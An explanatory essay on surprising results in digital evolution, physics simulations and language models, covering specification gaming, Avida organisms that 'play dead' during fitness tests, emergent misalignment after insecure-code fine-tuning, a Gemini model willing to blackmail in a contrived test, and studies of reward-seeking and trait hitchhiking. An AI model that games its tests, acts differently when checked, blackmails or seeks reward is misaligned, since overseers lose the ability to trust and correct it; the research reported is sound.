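In digital evolution, a computer copies simulated organisms or programs with random changes. It often selects the ones that score best on a fitness function, a formula for what the researcher wants. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in the field for stories of surprising results and published 32 of the roughly 90 they received. Because they asked for surprises, we can't use the collection to estimate how common such results are, but it describes many of them in detail.

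Before his jumping creatures, Sims tried to evolve creatures that could move across land, scoring them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and reached high speeds by falling over. Some somersaulted to keep going. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. The falling creatures exposed a flaw in his measure but revealed little about how animals came to walk, since animals gain nothing by toppling over quickly.

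GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each repair by the tests it passes. Researchers used it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the score depended on how closely the output matched target files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores. Researchers learned about their tests from these results. The results also illustrate the rule that you get what you select for, but people who breed proteins in the laboratory already knew that.

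A case from Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves and compete, is harder to classify. Charles Ofria wanted to study how these digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. To do so, he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent.

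Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, in effect "playing dead". He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but speeds continued to rise. The organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and they now performed these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

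The organisms' response to the fixed inputs mainly reveals a flaw in Ofria's set-up. But after he corrected it, the population got past the test in another way. This suggests more generally that if organisms die out because of what they do during a test, selection favours those that behave differently during the test than at other times. Someone could have worked this out without Avida, and only biologists can find out whether it matters in nature, but the run gave researchers a good reason to look for it.

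In another Avida study, Richard Lenski and colleagues set out to study how organisms evolve a complex ability, checking whether two numbers are equal. The ability evolved in about half of their populations. In several of these, some of the mutations leading to it were harmful, and two of those halved the organism's fitness. Each harmful mutation helped a later mutation complete the ability. This result depends on copying, mutation and selection, which also occur in living things, rather than on a loophole in a score. The study therefore supports a claim about what evolution can do, but not about how any particular organ evolved.

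### Telling a discovery from an artefact

Researchers have several ways to check an unexpected output, and each can miss some errors.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run with finer steps or cells | Errors of approximation | Mistakes in the equations |
| Have other people write the program again | Mistakes in the code | Errors of a method that both programs use |
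| Use a different method of computing | Errors peculiar to one method | Mistakes in the equations |
| Run a limiting case with a known answer | Errors that also affect that case | Errors that arise only in new conditions |
| Compare the output with the target | Mistakes in the equations | Errors that happen to imitate the target |

The simulations of freezing spheres, black holes and the vibrating chain passed several of these checks. Wood and Jacobson confirmed the freezing with a simulation that used random moves instead of collisions, other relativists wrote simpler programs to test Choptuik's result, and Fermi's team ran their chain with ordinary springs, for which they knew the correct result.

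Finer cells do not always lead to a settled answer. *Isothermal Fragmentation* (2018) gives the example of a filament at constant temperature, which collapses towards infinite density before it can break up, so the results of a correct simulation should keep changing as the cells get smaller.

Chaotic systems pose a different difficulty, because any small change to the method leads to a different run. Khullar, Grudić and colleagues (2026), in *Star Formation Mitosis*, dealt with this by comparing runs statistically. They simulated gas clouds as collections of particles to test whether splitting the particles into smaller ones during a run distorts the results. Across about 220 simulations, splitting mostly changed the results no more than changing the random starting motions did. They also repeated the test that Truelove's team had used, and all six runs with splitting produced a single filament.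 A coarse run without splitting produced two dense spots, but this did not surprise them because its particles were too large to represent the densest gas properly.

### Why surprises face a harder check

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a ship. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions, which Lehman and colleagues call "suspiciously" good, appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no mistake in the evolutionary program, so he examined the simulated physics. Some solutions produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the recorded value rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score. He might not have looked for the error if the solutions had been only decent.

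His suspicion was reasonable. Suppose a team runs 1,000 simulations, with these results:

| | Expected output | Surprising output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 890 | 10 |
| Wrong because of an error | 40 | 60 |

Errors caused 60 of the 70 surprising outputs, or about 86%, but only 4% of the expected ones. A team with limited time should therefore check the surprising outputs first. But if it checks only those, it will miss the 40 errors that produced outputs it expected.

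The false break-up of gas clouds seems to fit this pattern. Astronomers needed an explanation for double stars, and the simulations supplied one. Comparing the results with observations only made the error more convincing, because double stars are common. Klein, Fisher and McKee concluded that many published simulations had used too coarse a grid and given misleading results. Truelove's team exposed the problem by removing the supposed cause of the fragments and checking whether they disappeared, a test researchers can also apply to results that nobody doubts.

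Stricter testing can also confirm a surprising result. For a switching problem, Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution with fewer rules than seemed possible. He suspected an error and tested the solution on every possible input, but it was correct on all of them. It relied on the order in which the software applied the rules, which the experimenters had not thought of as part of the solution.

Researchers who suspect an error may dismiss a real finding as an artefact. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying simulated organisms that helped their neighbours at a cost to themselves. Some populations kept the costly genes far longer than others. He found that these genes overlapped with essential ones, so mutations could rarely damage one without the other. He assumed this was an uninteresting artefact of the program, but colleagues at a lab meeting told him that genes overlap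 in nature too.

Carole Knibbe nearly missed a finding for the opposite reason. In her simulations, organisms with higher mutation rates evolved smaller genomes, and the parts that do not code for anything shrank too. She mentioned this to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret as a trivial result. Duret told her it was a scoop, because no existing model had predicted that the non-coding part would shrink.

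## Unexpected capabilities in trained neural networks

Feldt wrote a search procedure, and the computer used it to find the brake controllers that exploited his faulty physics simulation. People build neural networks in a similar way, and the networks sometimes turn out to have abilities that nobody planned.

A neural network is a long calculation made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The builders choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of the units, and an objective, which scores the network's output. The weights usually start random. In training, the computer runs the network on some examples, works out how a tiny change to each weight would affect the score, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the score. It repeats this many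 times.

A language model is a network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is trained mainly to reduce its loss, the average surprisal of the actual next token.

### What the builders write and what the data add

A trained network is a fully specified model, like the insect model with its one constant, because anyone who has the file of its weights can repeat every multiplication. The weights also follow from what the builders supplied. If the builders repeated the training with the same architecture, objective, random starting weights and examples in the same order, they would get the same weights, apart from differences in how machines round numbers.

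Unlike the constant in the insect model, the weights of a language model are not chosen by a person. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute without a break would take a person about 1,700 years.

In a 2018 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that language systems work much better if they start with no linguistic knowledge. He added that a trained system has a lot of such knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". Fortune (2026) published the remark in an excerpt from a book by Robert Wright, who notes that AI researchers took a while to work out how these systems represent the meanings of words. "Put in" is as ambiguous here as it was for the insect model, because the knowledge came from people who unintentionally supplied it through the text they wrote,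 rather than from the builders.

Morgan assumes that the builder of a model knows what went into it. The builders of a language model have the training text but know its contents only in outline. Morgan also thinks that models lack the freedom of experimental subjects, but training text is largely a record of people acting freely. Berczi's program could not reproduce the low prices that Chamberlin's students reached. A network trained on transcripts of their bargaining might have done so, even if nobody could explain why they bargained that way.

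Morgan was writing about economic models, so applying her argument to networks is a further inference. Researchers who study language models more often compare them with nature. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) takes its general idea of emergence from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and *Emergence* (2025) discusses language models alongside physics, biology and sociology. Morgan could reply that the training text was written before training began, so the people who wrote it cannot react to a new situation as Chamberlin's students could. But an astronomer's old photographs are also fixed, and they can still show something that no theory explains.

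Researchers run most simulations to learn about something else, as an ecologist does when she models insects. People who test a language model usually want to learn about the model itself, so an unexpected result is direct evidence about what they are studying. They can still be wrong about whether a test measures the ability it is named after, a problem that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) examines.

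### Abilities that appear with scale

By 2022, researchers knew that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls predictably as builders add weights, training text and computing power together. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that particular abilities are much harder to predict. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% with 13 billion weights and 80% with 175 billion. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing gives 25%, all versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%. The full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

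Ganguli and colleagues wrote that a language model's overall loss is easier to predict than specific abilities such as three-digit addition, just as seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily weather. The loss averages over an enormous variety of text, and three-digit sums make up very little of it. They also noted that builders may not discover an ability until someone happens to type the right input. For example, a company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game called AI Dungeon, and players found they could get it to discuss any subject.

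Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They collected dozens of examples, some of which needed far larger networks than others.

| Ability | Model | Weights at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
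| Solving word problems by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

In the last case, builders had to revise an explanation. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its builders suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a network that could read text in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded without any such change, apparently because it was larger.

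Emergence in this sense depends on which networks people have already tried. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes hypothetical builders who had only used sufficiently large networks. They would never have seen small ones fail, so they could not have called any ability emergent by this definition, even if their networks were identical to ours.

### Whether the jumps come from the measure

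Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a network has to give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. Let N be the number of weights, and measure the loss with natural logarithms. Their simple model is then

- loss per digit = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative
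- chance of a correct digit: p = e^(−loss)
- chance that all five digits are correct ≈ p⁵

The last line treats mistakes in different digits as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true of real networks. In the table's example, the loss halves each time the network becomes ten times larger.

| Weights | Loss per digit | Correct digits | Average wrong digits out of five | Fully correct answers |
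|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 20% | 3.99 | 0.03% |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 2.75 | 1.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 1.65 | 13.5% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 0.91 | 36.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 0.48 | 60.7% |

The smallest network would probably get none of 100 test sums right. The number of wrong digits falls steadily as the networks get larger, but someone who saw only the last column might conclude that small networks cannot add and that the ability arrives suddenly.

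Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of measure, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four sizes of GPT-3. When they counted the changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they counted only fully correct answers but used many more problems, even the smallest network did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had listed appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when they used a measure based on the probability the network gives to the right answer. They also produced apparent jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports, by choosing a sufficiently strict measure.

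Like the fragments in the coarse simulations of gas clouds, these jumps can come from the method of study even if nothing sudden happens in the network. But this explains why the jumps are sharp better than it explains why nobody predicted them. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six tasks, that the loss improved in small networks whose scores were still close to chance, but this did not tell them how large a network had to be for its score to rise. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are "still unpredictable" because the paper does not explain which measures will jump or when. The strict measure is also worth keeping for practical purposes, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless on an invoice.

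The dispute has continued. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but not all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection but still counts sudden abilities among the most interesting results of scaling. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to do what Li asked for. Some researchers predict loss from computing power and then task scores from loss. Others first separate the tasks that follow a trend from those that don't. Prediction is also difficult because later training often brings out abilities a network already had, so networks built with similar computing power can perform very differently.

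A neural network can improve suddenly on single tasks while progressing steadily overall. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that a network's success rate on one task may jump from 0.5% to 90% during training, while the average over dozens of tasks rises steadily.

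Wei and colleagues called these changes phase transitions, and *Emergence* says that the comparison is more than a metaphor. For Choptuik's collapsing field, the same comparison led to a calculation of the exponent, but Wei and colleagues' definition describes the shape of a curve and gives no way to calculate where the jump will come. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) adds that accounts of phase transitions often follow a system through time, whereas people who study networks mostly compare different sizes, amounts of data and lengths of training.

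### A surprise that researchers traced to a mechanism

Sudden improvement can also happen while a single network is training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported training small networks on clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all possible division problems for a clock with 97 numbers and tested it on the rest. It answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on the others. Someone who stopped training once the network had memorised its examples would have concluded that it could not learn the rule. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

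In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network does addition. Their clock had 113 numbers, and the network had to find the number c that equals a + b on that clock. It does so roughly as follows:

1. It turns a and b into sines and cosines, as if each number were an angle on a dial. On a dial of frequency k, the angle for a is 2πka/113.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using rules for adding angles that appear in school trigonometry.
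3. It gives each possible answer c a score that depends on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is correct.
4. It adds up the scores from several dials and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network used five main frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single dial can barely distinguish some wrong answers from the right one. The dial of frequency 14, for example, gives 0.998 to an answer that is off by 8 and 1 to the correct answer. But if all five dials count equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the correct one totals 5.

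Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing these frequencies from the network's calculation, which ruined its performance, while removing the others did no harm. They found that the mechanism had been growing for thousands of rounds of training before the network's answers to new problems suddenly improved. At first the network relied mostly on memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large weights, which favoured the trigonometric method because it needs smaller ones. Test performance jumped once the network had discarded most of what it had memorised.

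The result surprised people, but they could explain it afterwards with familiar mathematics, as Morgan would expect. Finding the explanation took detective work, because reading the multiplications in order would not have revealed any trigonometry. The case is closer to McClintock's maize than Sugarscape is, in that Nanda and colleagues discovered a trigonometric method in the network that was missing from everything its builders had written. However, their network had a single layer and one task, and nobody has explained a whole large language model in this way.

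### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a surprising change in the behaviour of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally gives helpful and harmless answers. They trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help and received code with a security flaw, without any warning. The examples contained no political opinions or life advice. Yet on a selection of questions unrelated to code, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes claiming, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

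Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A model trained on secure code did not show it, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user requested it for a security class. The flaws alone therefore did not cause the change, and the apparent intention behind them seemed to matter. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to judge a list of possible results that included the real ones, which the researchers found very surprising. The team wrote that a full explanation was still an open problem.

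Later work partly explained why models trained to give people unsafe code without telling them also misbehave in other ways. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in these models that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in an ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Anthropic found similar patterns for other character traits in two smaller models, called them persona vectors, and used them to identify training examples that would shift a model's character. On this account, further training adjusts which kind of character the model imitates, and a character who secretly gives people unsafe code is likely to harm them in other ways too.

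If that is right, good behaviour should also spread, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models …* explains. OpenAI tested this by training a model on realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, humility about what it knows and openness to correction. A small amount of this training improved results on more than 80% of over 50 tests, compared with a model that had the same amount of other training. The persona account predicts this result, and someone could have derived the prediction before running the experiment, though the result does not prove that personas are the mechanism.

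For some other traits, researchers have found the general source without finding the cause. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced odd habits of Google's Gemini models, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test, to supervised fine-tuning. In this kind of training, a network learns to imitate sample answers, which in this case were written by another model, the teacher. Deleting the answers that show a bad habit often works poorly, though it seems the obvious way to remove the habit. For some small sets of questions, getting a different teacher to answer them removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the questions did not.

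Engels and Nanda considered seven possible reasons, but reported that they still did not know which examples, or which features of them, transferred the habits. They lacked this explanation even though they had the data and could repeat the training as often as they liked, so tracing a result to its source does not always explain it.

### Abilities that nobody trained for

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. The paper attributed the abilities to general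 improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without help.

In one test, Anthropic's models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The earlier Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partial control 29 more times. A month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

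An exploit usually needs several steps and fails if any one of them fails, so Schaeffer's argument may apply. If a model got each step of a ten-step exploit right 60% of the time, it would succeed in about 0.6% of attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed in about 60%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how steady general improvement could produce a jump like this one.

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren Millidge (2026), chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, doubted that the abilities came mainly from a research breakthrough or a larger network. He suspected that Anthropic had deliberately trained the model on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a network attempts a task and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Millidge was guessing from outside the company, whereas Anthropic knows what training it gave. But the word "explicitly" does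 not rule out training on coding tasks that use many of the same skills.

These abilities might have been predictable even if nobody trained the model for them. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and called it a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of security tests. Mythos Preview scored above the clear trend that Anthropic's earlier models had followed on the company's index of general ability. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this unsurprising because Mythos Preview was larger than those models. Someone who knew its size could therefore have predicted that it would be better without knowing that it would write 181 exploits for Firefox.

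### Forecasts about the whole field

A network's builders may be surprised by what it can do, and forecasters by how quickly the field advances. A network's abilities follow from its training, but when a company reaches a given score also depends on how much money companies raise, what methods they invent and what they decide to build. Forecasters therefore learn partly about people when a forecast fails, as Simon's engineers did when they first watched others use their time-sharing systems.

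Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened, and found that most were too low (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
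| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

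Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The leaders may have done well because they could see unreleased models, in which case other forecasters were surprised partly because they lacked that information. But people who always predict rapid progress will also look good when progress is rapid, even without inside information.

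Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% on a logarithmic scale. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, says that some people have predicted AI's abilities well by extending the straight lines on such graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. The high scores therefore did not surprise everyone, although this method does not explain why the trends follow straight lines.

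### Towards a theory of what training selects

Since traits can spread during training without anyone choosing them, some researchers have borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If each answer's s stays fixed, then

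change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) = average of (ω · s) − (average of ω) · (average of s)

where all the averages use the probabilities before the step. Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer, and a training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 24% |
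| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 32% |

The share of flattering answers rises from 40% to 44%, although the reward depends only on correctness. The equation gives the same increase, since 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Flattery spreads because it often accompanies correct answers, like the gene that spread alongside helpful mutations in the *E. coli* flasks. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* also includes simulations in which the reward followed the same course but the trait followed different ones. Builders who watch only the reward could therefore miss such a change.

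The equation does not predict anything by itself, because ω depends on the probabilities after the step, which are known only once the step has been carried out. In this form, the equation holds whatever the training does. It becomes useful for prediction if relations measured early in training persist. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that the early correlation between a trait and the reward indicates which way the trait will move, but not always how far.

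In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It also makes a testable prediction that training a network on more varied tasks, with the same total computing power, should favour strategies that work on many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. If such predictions prove right, the framework would give builders warning of some traits before a training run, which Betley and colleagues did not have.

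The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed so far. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of reinforcement learning and trained each on invented documents describing what its grader liked and what someone else, such as its users, wanted instead. The later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in data, size and training, and nobody yet knows which difference explains the conflicting results.
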